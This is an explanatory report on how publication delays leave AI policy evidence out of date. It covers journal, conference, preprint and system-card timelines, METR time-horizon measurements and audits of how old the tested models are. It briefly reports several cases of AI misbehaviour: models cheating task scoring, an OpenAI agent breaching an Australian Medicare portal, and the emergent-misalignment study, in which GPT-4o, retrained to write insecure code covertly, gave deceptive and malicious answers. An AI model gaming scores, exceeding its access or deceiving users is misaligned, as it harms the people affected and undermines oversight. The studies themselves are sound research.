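# Publication lag and the evidence behind AI policy

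## What counts as evidence in AI policy, and why does its age matter?

Publication lag is the time between doing research and publishing it in a given outlet. It occurs in every science, but it affects research on artificial intelligence more than most because developers release new models every few months. A study of one model can come out when several successors are already in use. Governments writing rules for these systems need to know what the systems can do, what harm they have done and which safeguards work. The evidence they read ranges from research that went through months of expert review to documents that a company posted on its website the same day it released the product they describe.

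### Who needs the evidence, and for what

The word "policymakers" covers several groups. Legislators pass laws and leave much of the reading to their staff. Ministries draft bills and decide where money goes. Regulators turn broad laws into detailed requirements and enforce them. International bodies such as the United Nations can rarely compel anyone, but they publish assessments and principles that governments borrow from.

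In the United States, anyone can submit research to a federal regulator. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that Congress delegates much of its lawmaking to federal agencies, and that an agency that wants a new rule generally publishes a draft, invites comments and must consider them before it issues the final version. A 2021 Biden administration memorandum committed agencies to the "best available science and data". The Trump administration withdrew it four years later and told agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. Neither instruction specifies which studies qualify.

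How good the evidence has to be depends on the decision. A ministry setting priorities needs to know which harms are common or growing, but can use rough numbers. Someone drafting a rule needs to know whether the safeguard it would require works. Setting a threshold requires a specific figure. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and such a threshold can become outdated as training methods improve. When a company releases a surprising model, officials may have only weeks to decide whether to respond, which is too little time to commission a study.

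### The channels, and who checks them

Evidence reaches these people by several routes, which differ mainly in speed and in who sees the work before the public does.

| Channel | What it is | Who checks it before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Journal article | A research paper in a scholarly periodical | Editors and, usually, two or more independent specialists |
| Conference paper | A paper that a scientific meeting has selected; in AI the top meetings carry as much prestige as journals | Independent specialists, who review all submissions in one round |
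| Book | A long treatment of a subject, or a collection of chapters | An editor; academic presses also ask outside readers |
| Preprint | A research paper that its authors make public before peer review, usually on a server such as arXiv | The authors; the server's moderators screen for topic and basic form, and do not vouch for the results |
| Company post | An article on a developer's own website about a result, a product or a problem | The company's researchers, lawyers and press staff |
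| System card | A developer's own report on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards, usually issued at release | The developer; outside testers sometimes contribute findings |
| Outside evaluation | A test of a model by a body that did not build it, such as a government institute or a nonprofit | The evaluator; sometimes also the developer, if it gave private access |
| Incident report | An account of a harm or near miss involving an AI system | It varies: a regulator, the editors of a database, or nobody |

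Peer review is the independent checking that journals and conferences organise. Company posts, system cards and most outside evaluations are grey literature, which is material published outside journals, conferences and academic publishers. The same work often appears in more than one form, as when a preprint later becomes a conference paper.

Peer review is a weaker guarantee than outsiders tend to assume. Reviewers read the manuscript but seldom rerun the experiments. They are also busy. NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). Bommasani wants the conference to do more for policy, but says its review process gives only "some signal" about which evidence is rigorous.

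Outside evaluations have a different weakness. They give policymakers an independent judgement, but policymakers may have to take much of the basis for it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

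### Certifying one study, synthesising many

Evidence certification means deciding whether a single piece of evidence is credible, while evidence synthesis means combining many pieces, some of which may conflict, into one assessment. A careful experiment may pass certification and still conflict with nineteen others, and an official who has seen only that experiment will be misinformed.

Medicine has formal methods for both. Reviewers score individual trials against checklists of known biases. Organisations such as Cochrane, a network that specialises in systematic reviews, search databases for every relevant study, screen the results, extract the data and combine them by a method fixed in advance. The GRADE scheme rates the certainty of the result from high to very low. Bommasani cites GRADE as an example of how a mature field decides what is credible enough for policy, but it grades the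 whole body of evidence on a question, so it does some of both jobs.

AI policy has no widely used equivalent, and people rely instead on proxies such as peer review or the laboratory's reputation. The nearest thing to a regular synthesis is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. Ninety-six experts produced the first edition. As Bommasani points out, they did not require sources to be peer reviewed. They judged each source on its originality, its impact and how open it was about methods, limitations and opposing views. That may well be the right approach in a field where so much appears as preprints and company reports, but it depends on having a large group of experts. An official reading a week-old preprint has no comparable scale for judging it.

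The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), draws on evidence published before December 2025 and describes this evidence base as "uneven". Harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity have robust empirical support. For risks that future capabilities may bring, the report had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

Bommasani distinguishes a further step, scientific consensus, meaning general agreement among experts as rigorous evidence accumulates. A synthesis can stop at reporting that experts disagree. Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, also meet repeatedly to seek a shared position through debate, attach standard likelihood terms to what remains uncertain, and record dissent. Bommasani found no established process of this kind for AI policy, though that finding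 predates the UN's scientific panel on AI.

### How fast the subject changes

Medical reviews go out of date too. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that reviews in fields with a high rate of publication stay current for a median of just under three years. In *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, only 37% of Cochrane's reviews of treatments had received an update, after a median of 57 months. This delay is often tolerable in medicine because the treatment under study stays the same. New trials accumulate, but a drug that lowered blood pressure ten years ago will, with some exceptions, do the same for a similar patient today. AI developers, by contrast, replace the systems under study several times within the life of one such review.

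METR has the best-known measure of how quickly AI capabilities are improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. That length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks.

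The "length" in question is a time horizon, and the term is easy to misread. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the measurement starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. It then prepares the model by choosing the tools and settings that bring out what it can do (a step known as elicitation), runs it six times on each task, and looks for runs in which the model cheated the scoring. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

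p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

So a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people do. The model's chance of success also varies across two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

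The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, so they leave out most of what makes ordinary jobs messy. Results on other kinds of task can be very different. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Work that calls for judgement is even harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI tests.

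METR's time-horizon estimates for individual models are rough. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the note's author, who helped write the original paper, said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time.

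Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases, so a doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. But the leading models had passed the half-hour mark by early 2025, and beyond it the relation between human time and difficulty is close to a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale, so this objection applies mostly to the older part of the trend.

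Even people who follow these measurements professionally struggle to stay up to date. On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, when a newer model had already reached around 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative". METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was still close to the January guess, although the two are only loosely comparable because the tasks had changed.

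### Right, current and in time

Complaints that AI research is out of date tend to mix three separate questions: whether the finding was right about the systems the researchers tested, whether it still describes the systems people use now, and whether it reached anyone in time for them to act on it.

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes a typical case, an Oxford University study which found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they phrased their questions. The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. The newer release doesn't make the finding wrong about those three models, but it is unclear whether the finding applies to later ones. Many readers face the same doubt, because published evaluations typically test models that are already more than a year old, as *When Technology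 Outruns Science* (2026) documents.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) distinguishes model age from claim currency. Model age is the time between the release of the newest model a study tested and when the study appeared. Claim currency is how well a conclusion still holds after the models and tools have changed. A statement that GPT-4o scored 68% on a test in September 2024 stays true, but the next release may falsify a statement that "large language models" score 68%, because it describes a changing population.

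Claims about AI go out of date at different rates. Iacono expects rankings, pass rates and statements that AI "cannot" do something to go out of date first. OpenAI's reported score on one standard coding test rose from 33.2% with GPT-4o to 74.9% with GPT-5, though the test conditions also changed, so the newer model does not account for all of the gain. Refusals and costs change whenever a company alters its product. Findings about trust, learning or how an institution adopts a tool often last longer. Iacono proposes this ordering but has not tested it. It is still useful for interpreting the Oxford study, whose error rates have probably changed. People may still have trouble describing their symptoms, unless newer models have become better at asking about them.

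Whether evidence arrives in time depends on the policymaker's schedule as well as the researcher's. Even a good study may come too late to influence a rule if it appears a week after the comment period closes. Most research on this problem comes from health policy. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use…* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies of what helps or hinders officials in using research. According to the tally in *Reducing the global burden of Preterm Birth through knowledge transfer and exchange*, 63 of those studies named good availability and access as a help, more than named any other factor. *Designing a rapid response program to support evidence-informed decision-making* lists a lack of timely, relevant research among the most frequently reported barriers. Timely evidence can still be inaccessible. METR's assessment of Anthropic used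 fresh evidence, but redactions kept most of the best of it from the public. Officials who wait for better evidence also risk getting it too late to use, a problem that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), quoting the international report, calls the "evidence dilemma".

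## How long does each kind of publication take?

Publication lag begins with the research, but few papers record when the experiments took place. Most figures on delay count from the day an editor received the manuscript. They leave out the time spent on experiments, writing and earlier submissions that were rejected, so the full lag is usually longer than reported.

### Journals

An author sends a manuscript to one journal at a time because most journals forbid simultaneous submissions. An editor reads it and may reject it without consulting anyone. Otherwise, the editor finds specialists to review it, they send comments, and the author revises. Selective journals often repeat this cycle. After acceptance, the publisher copy-edits and typesets the article and asks the author to check the result. An online-only journal can then post it immediately, while one that publishes in issues may put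 it in a queue.

Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, timed this process for 2,700 papers in 135 journals. The average time from submission to final publication was 9 months in chemistry and 18 months in business and economics. The wait before acceptance varied mostly between papers in the same journal, so authors could not predict it well from a journal's usual speed. The wait after acceptance depended mainly on the journal and could last a year or more at journals with a large backlog.

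Much of this delay comes from custom. Björk and Solomon cite the economist Glenn Ellison, who found that review times at five leading economics journals rose from 8.7 months in 1970 to 20.7 months in 1999, mainly because editors and reviewers asked for more rounds of revision. Over roughly the same period, delays at a group of chemistry and physics journals fell slightly, to under six months. Online publishing also shortened delays. In one comparison, journals from the open-access publisher BioMed Central took 4.8 months on average, against 8.9 months for journals run by scientific societies.

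*When Technology Outruns Science* provides more recent figures specific to AI, based on papers that compare language models. Among 545 journal articles with usable dates, the median time from receipt to online publication was 137 days, or about four and a half months. Twenty-five took a year or more.

The two studies differ in method and sample, so comparing them doesn't show that journals have become two to four times faster since 2013. The newer study measures the time until an article first goes online, whereas Björk and Solomon measured the time until final publication, which often meant a place in an issue. A median is also less sensitive than an average to a few very slow papers, and the newer sample leans heavily towards health research, where journals were already fairly quick.

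Neither study counts time lost to rejection. If one journal rejects a paper after four months and another publishes it 137 days after receiving it, the paper's recorded lag is 137 days, even though anyone waiting to use the result has waited more than eight months since the first submission.

### Conferences

Machine-learning conferences review papers on a fixed schedule, while journal review is open-ended. The deadline for full papers for NeurIPS 2026 was 6 May 2026. Authors received their reviews on 22 July, 77 days later. From 27 July they had one week to discuss the reviews with the reviewers and the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing. Reviewers and area chairs then had another week to confer without the authors. Decisions went out on 24 September, 141 days after the deadline. The main conference opens on 8 December in Sydney and a day later in Atlanta and Paris,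 so accepted papers are presented at least 216 days after the deadline.

These conferences take 141 days to reach a decision, despite their reputation for speed. That is almost the same as the 137 days the median journal article in the recent sample took from receipt to publication. The advantage of a conference is its fixed end date, which means no paper spends a year in review, as some do at journals. Authors get one exchange with their reviewers, and a reviewer who wants six more months of experiments can only recommend rejection.

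But conferences cause delays of their own. A team that finished its experiments on 7 May had missed the NeurIPS deadline and had to find another conference or wait a year. A team whose paper NeurIPS rejected in September had spent almost five months in review and had to start again elsewhere.

Workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to the main conference, are quicker. NeurIPS suggested that workshop organisers take submissions until 29 August 2026 and required them to decide by 29 September. Work finished in late August can therefore appear in the same week as main-conference papers from early May. But a month leaves less time for checking, and workshops often accept work in progress. An official who sees "NeurIPS 2026" on a paper should check whether it went through the main conference or a workshop.

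### Books, preprints and company documents

Books are usually the slowest channel. Writing one often takes a year or more. An academic press also waits for outside readers' reports, and commonly needs most of a year to edit, print and distribute the book after receiving the final manuscript. A collection of chapters by different people also has to wait for its slowest contributor. A book is therefore a poor source on what the latest model can do, but a reasonable one for the history of a regulator or an argument about liability, because model releases affect those topics less.

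Preprints are at the fast end of the range. A paper uploaded to arXiv normally appears within a few working days, after a basic screening by volunteer moderators. Moderators can hold a paper for longer, move it to another category or decline it. Authors can later replace the paper with a corrected version, so two people who cite the same preprint may have read different texts.

A company post has no outside timetable, so the company can publish it the day its researchers finish the work or many months later. Posts seldom state when the company ran its tests, so readers often cannot tell how old the results are.

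System cards usually come out on the same day as the model, because the developer tests the model and writes the card before release. Outsiders without early access can't begin testing until the model is public, so their results come later. The developer also chooses which of its own results to include in the card.

| Channel | Start and end of the count | Time | What makes it longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
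| Journal article | Receipt to publication | Median of 137 days to online publication for recent AI comparisons (*When Technology Outruns Science*); averages of 9 months in chemistry and 18 in business and economics to final publication (Björk and Solomon) | Extra rounds of review, a backlog, earlier rejections |
| Conference paper | Deadline to decision, then to the meeting | 141 days, then 216 days in all (NeurIPS, 2026) | A missed deadline or a rejection |
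| Workshop paper | Suggested submission date to latest decision | 31 days (NeurIPS, 2026) | Waiting for the meeting itself |
| Book | Final manuscript to publication | Roughly a year | Writing time, late contributors |
| Preprint | Upload to public posting | Usually a few working days | Moderators' queries, limits on submissions |
| Company post | Finished work to public posting | From the same day to many months | Legal and commercial review |
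| System card | Model release to publication of the card | Usually the same day | The developer's choice to publish later or not at all |

### Two findings on the way to *Nature*

Many AI papers appear in more than one of these channels. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model built for multi-step reasoning problems in mathematics and coding. The company posted a preprint about the model on 22 January, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper 238 days later, on 17 September.

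Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to reviewers by toning down language that described the model as if it were a person, and by adding detail about its training data and safety. The supplementary material also gave the training cost for the first time, at $294,000. That figure is easy to misuse because it excludes the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had spent on the base model it built on.

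The reviewers also asked about press reports from January that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the base model's training data came from the web and would have included some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not be completely sure, but was reassured because other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's method and their results suggested that it worked well enough without copying.

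Those laboratories had not needed to wait for *Nature*, because the preprint and the model were already public. Replication and peer review happened at the same time, and on this question replication provided the better evidence. Peer review did lead DeepSeek to answer questions it might otherwise have ignored. Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review.

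By September, though, the paper could do little to shape first impressions of R1. The model had helped set off a fall in the US stock market in January, and users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on applying this kind of training to language models.

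The other finding took longer. On 24 February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security holes without telling the user. When they asked the retrained model about subjects that the new training data didn't cover, it sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or argued that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

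Betley and colleagues presented the work in a talk at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, on 15 July 2025, 141 days after the preprint. The *Nature* version came out on 14 January 2026, 324 days after the preprint and about six months after the talk.

That version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), extended the earlier paper with systematic experiments and drew together studies that other groups had published in the meantime. It reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models. The rate for GPT-4o was about 20%, compared with zero before the extra training. The conference paper had left a comprehensive explanation to future work, but the later one reports that the new experiments shed light on some of the mechanisms.

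It is hard to say how much of this is due to peer review. Scientific American links particular changes in the DeepSeek paper to the reviewers' comments, but Betley and colleagues may have added their experiments because reviewers asked, because the field had advanced or because a longer paper had room for them. Part of the 324 days was therefore spent on more research rather than waiting. In both cases the main result stood, while review and extra time brought better documentation and a wider set of tests.

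Journal publication also led outside experts to explain the result. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) gathered comments from three of them on the day the paper appeared. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School pointed out that the bad behaviour came from deliberate retraining, so the risk was low for people using ordinary commercial models but higher for organisations that retrain models or buy retrained ones. A policymaker who knew the finding only from alarming quotations would have found that distinction useful 324 days earlier.

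Another of the experts, Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia, praised the methods but noted that the article dated from months earlier and did not cover current models. If AI kept improving at the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of task it can complete would double about three times in 324 days. The usual lag between such papers and current models is a separate measurement, and it depends on more than the time in review.

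### When preprints slow down

arXiv can post papers quickly because its moderators do so little to each one, but they now have far more papers to deal with. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The 2026 batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or roughly one for every four or five papers. The growth has been much steeper in AI itself. According to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response, submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years.

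arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions. It announced on 31 October 2025, in *Attention Authors* (2025), that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. A review article surveys existing research, and a position paper argues for a view. The Decoder adds that arXiv had never officially accepted either type. Moderators had let them in at their discretion, until AI tools made them easy to produce in bulk. Ordinary research papers were unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology.

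This matters for policy because surveys and position papers are among the formats that non-specialists find easiest to use. NeurIPS has a position paper track with the same dates as its main track, so an author who submitted on 6 May 2026 had to wait until 24 September for the acceptance that arXiv now requires. Before arXiv added this requirement, the same paper could have been posted there within days. The author can still put it on a personal website, but fewer researchers will come across it there.

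Other measures deal with careless use of AI. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit a language model's output without checking it risk a one-year suspension. The evidence must be unmistakable, such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers.

The broadest restriction took effect on 1 October 2026. arXiv now limits each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, in any field, and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools.

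Most researchers will never notice a limit of two papers a month. Someone with a third paper ready on 10 October had to wait three weeks or ask a co-author to submit it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to rely on co-authors in this way, since the limit applies only to the person who submits. Researchers who work alone do not have that option. Updates to existing papers fall under a separate, looser rule, so the limit should not stop authors from correcting mistakes.

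Avasthi objects that moderators' time now limits how much science gets posted, even though researchers with AI tools can go from a question to a result in days. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so one refusal uses half the monthly allowance. These complaints are fair, but moderators' time was already scarce. Without a cap, large numbers of weak papers would take up that time and could delay everyone else's work.

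The cap does not seem to have eased the load so far. Times Higher Education reported in November 2026 that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. Most of the growth may come from people who submit only one or two papers a month, or teams may be spreading their papers among co-authors, but the totals alone cannot show which.

### When system cards come late

The timing of a system card depends largely on the developer, whereas a preprint server applies the same rules to everyone. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, describing that version as experimental. It published the model card, its term for a system card, about three weeks later, in mid-April. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

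Three weeks is a short lag for a journal, but a system card is most useful at release, when people are deciding whether to adopt the model and outside testers have barely started. In both cases, the company's own label for the product, "experimental" or "not frontier", determined whether and when the public would see safety results.

The lag was longer for DeepSeek's R1. Anyone could download the model from January 2025, but DeepSeek published some safety details only in September, in the *Nature* paper, after reviewers had asked for them. Tunstall told Scientific American that outsiders will struggle to judge how risky such systems are unless developers routinely publish this kind of detail. A late warning is a bigger problem with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies people already have.

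### When incidents come to light

Reports of actual harm can take as long as research papers, even though they need no peer review. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in November 2026 in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The delay was two to four months, depending on the exact dates, which is about as long as journals take to review and publish many AI papers.

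The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For those months, the officials responsible for the portal could not investigate the breach, warn anyone it might have affected or check whether other government systems had the same weakness. Anyone drafting rules for AI agents that summer also did not know about a highly relevant case.

A delay like this can include both the time a company takes to notice what its system did and the time it then takes to tell someone. The total length of the Medicare delay does not show how long each part took. A legal reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident would shorten only the second part. How soon the company notices depends on how closely it monitors its agents.

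## How out of date is research on AI when it appears?

Model age is the time from the release of the newest model in a study to the study's publication. Anyone can calculate it, because model release dates are public. It includes the wait before researchers adopted the model, the tests, the writing, any rejections and the final review. Most figures for publication lag leave out the time before submission.

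Four audits from 2026 measure how far research lags behind AI models. Irene Gabashvili's *When Technology Outruns Science* measures the lag in days for papers that evaluate language models, and Iacono does the same for a small, hand-picked set. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, by Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, measures it in quarters of a year and covers only medicine. *Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, measures how much weaker the tested models were than the best one available at the time.

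| Audit | Papers | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *When Technology Outruns Science* | 1,845, from 2023 to November 2026 | Days from model release to publication | Median of 474 (504.5 for journal articles, 218 for preprints) |
| Iacono | 40, from July 2025 to July 2026 | Days from model release to publication | Median of 281 (395 for journal articles, 56 for preprints) |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 medical papers, from January 2023 to June 2026 | Quarters from model release to publication | Mean of 1.33 in early 2023, 6.08 in spring 2026 |
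| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668, from 2022 to April 2026 | Points behind the best model on a capability index, on the day of testing | Median of 10.45 (3.52 for the 746 papers that state a test date) |

### Older models, and almost always a successor

Gabashvili's median lag is 474 days, or 15.6 months. This understates how old the evidence is, because it counts only the newest model in each paper, even where most of the results come from older ones. The median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. Some of the early rise was unavoidable, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and few papers from 2023 could have tested a chatbot more than a year old. But the lag kept growing for the most out-of-date papers, and in 2026 one paper in ten tested nothing released in the previous three and a half years.

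The median lag has levelled off, but developers now release new models so often that few papers appear before the model they studied has a successor. Of the 711 papers from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor, up from 69% in 2023. A successor is a later model from the same developer or product line. It may be no better at the task studied, and the older model may still be on sale.

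More than three-quarters of these papers concern health, where the median was 14.2 months. Gabashvili reports that Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026) found the same median for 5,343 medical papers, 94% of which tested models that already had newer releases. The estimate is therefore fairly reliable for medicine, but it is weaker evidence about law or education.

Iacono chose 40 studies for their variety, so the lower median of 281 days is not an estimate for the whole field. The set was small enough for one person to check every record. One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, but the newest model in the paper was still about 287 days old. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were between 455 and 722 days old. A recent preprint therefore doesn't always test recent models, although the typical preprint in both audits was much more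 current than the typical journal article.

### Most of the delay comes before submission

Gabashvili examined 545 journal articles that gave the date on which the journal received the manuscript. The median model was already 299 days old by then, and the median article took another 137 days to appear. Faster peer review alone could therefore remove about a third of the delay.

Among the articles published after a newer model had succeeded the one they studied, 80.6% had also reached the journal after the newer model's release. In the quarter of articles with the oldest models, the median model was 719 days old when the journal received the manuscript, compared with 110 days in the quarter with the newest. The time from receipt to publication differed much less, at about 169 days and 79 days.

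The 299 days include some peer review, however, because they cover any time lost to earlier rejections. They also cover ethics approval, data collection, writing and the time when a model was available but the team had not yet chosen it. Review's real share of the delay is therefore probably more than a third, but how much more is unknown because the published dates do not separate these stages.

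Gabashvili found little sign that more demanding studies, which take longer to run, used older models. The median model was 265.5 days old in basic evaluations and 275 days old in complex ones when the journal received the manuscript or the preprint was posted. Models were somewhat older in studies that relied on human judges than in automated studies (314.5 days against 261), but the difference could be due to chance, and Gabashvili could not tell which method most of the papers had used.

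The models in preprints were a median of 218 days old at posting, younger than the models in journal manuscripts at submission. The two groups contain different papers, so people who post preprints may work faster or pick newer models. If a journal author posted the manuscript on the day of submission, readers would avoid the 137-day wait for review and production, but the models would already be 299 days old.

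Review occasionally makes a paper more current. In 11 of the 556 articles with a receipt date, the newest model came out after the journal had received the manuscript, most likely because the authors added it during revision. Iacono also found journal articles that gained newer models this way. Authors clearly reran some of their evaluation on a successor model in only three of the 40 studies.

### How far behind the best model

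Model age says nothing about how good the model was. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and the cheaper, weaker Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so a study of either has the same model age. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore measured distance in capability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds the index by combining each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and sets GPT-5 at 150. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. The scores mean nothing in isolation, only in comparison with each other. For each paper,

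gap = score of the best public model on the day of testing − score of the best model the paper tested

The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between those two Claude models. The median ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education, and about one paper in six had no gap. The gap grew by roughly 4 points a year. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over a similar period, so the models in papers improved at about two-thirds of that pace. These figures come from the September 2026 version of the audit and differ from those in the first version, posted in May.

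The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on an assumption about when the tests took place. The gap is meant to be measured up to the day of testing, so that it excludes publication delay, but only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the two researchers could analyse stated when that was. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming 365 days lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

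At 12.5 points a year, a gap of 10.45 is ten months of progress and a gap of 3.52 is just over three months. The smaller figure may be more accurate for journal articles. In Gabashvili's sample, the median article spent 137 days between receipt and publication, so assuming 180 days leaves about six weeks for analysis, writing and any earlier rejections. If the tests usually happened closer to a year before publication, researchers were only slightly behind when they ran them, and fell further behind while they wrote up and published. But papers that state their test date are unusual. They are far more common in medicine than in coding, and their authors may be more careful or have better access to new models.

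The gap on the day of publication matters more to a policymaker, and the calculation with no delay approximates it. That calculation gives a gap of 14.84 points, or about 14 months of progress, which is close to the 15.6 months Gabashvili found by counting days.

The index figures have two further weaknesses. First, many authors write only "ChatGPT" without giving a version, and Gringras and Salahshoor count that as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. When they instead inferred the version from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points. Second, Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Ten points near the bottom of the scale may represent more or less improvement than ten points near the top.

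### From one model to "AI"

Old tests would mislead fewer people if researchers always named the model they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts instead state their conclusion about "AI" or language models as a class. An AI model read the 18,565 abstracts. Comparison with 231 papers that two people had coded by hand showed that it had missed about a quarter of such claims, so the researchers corrected the total upwards. Using only one person's judgements as the standard gives 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the person, so "about half" is as precise as the evidence allows. The odds that an abstract makes such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

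Readers who stop at the abstract are the most likely to be misled. A legislative aide may read that language models struggle with legal reasoning, when the researchers tested one cheap model without web search. The full paper often does not make clear what was tested either. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and using it can change the results considerably. Of the papers that tested such a model, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether the mode was on. Iacono found that seven of 40 studies identified the exact model version they had tested. Several of these researchers propose reporting checklists.

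Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions tested older and weaker models than papers with positive ones. Such a difference might be expected if older and weaker models fail more often, but the estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, and could easily be zero. Anyone who discounts old evidence should therefore discount encouraging studies as well as discouraging ones.

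### The most rigorous studies test the oldest models

Medicine relies on randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use a treatment or tool, or to go without it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median randomised trial of a language model tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. In half of the trials, neither the title nor the abstract specified which version was tested, a higher share than for any other type of original study.

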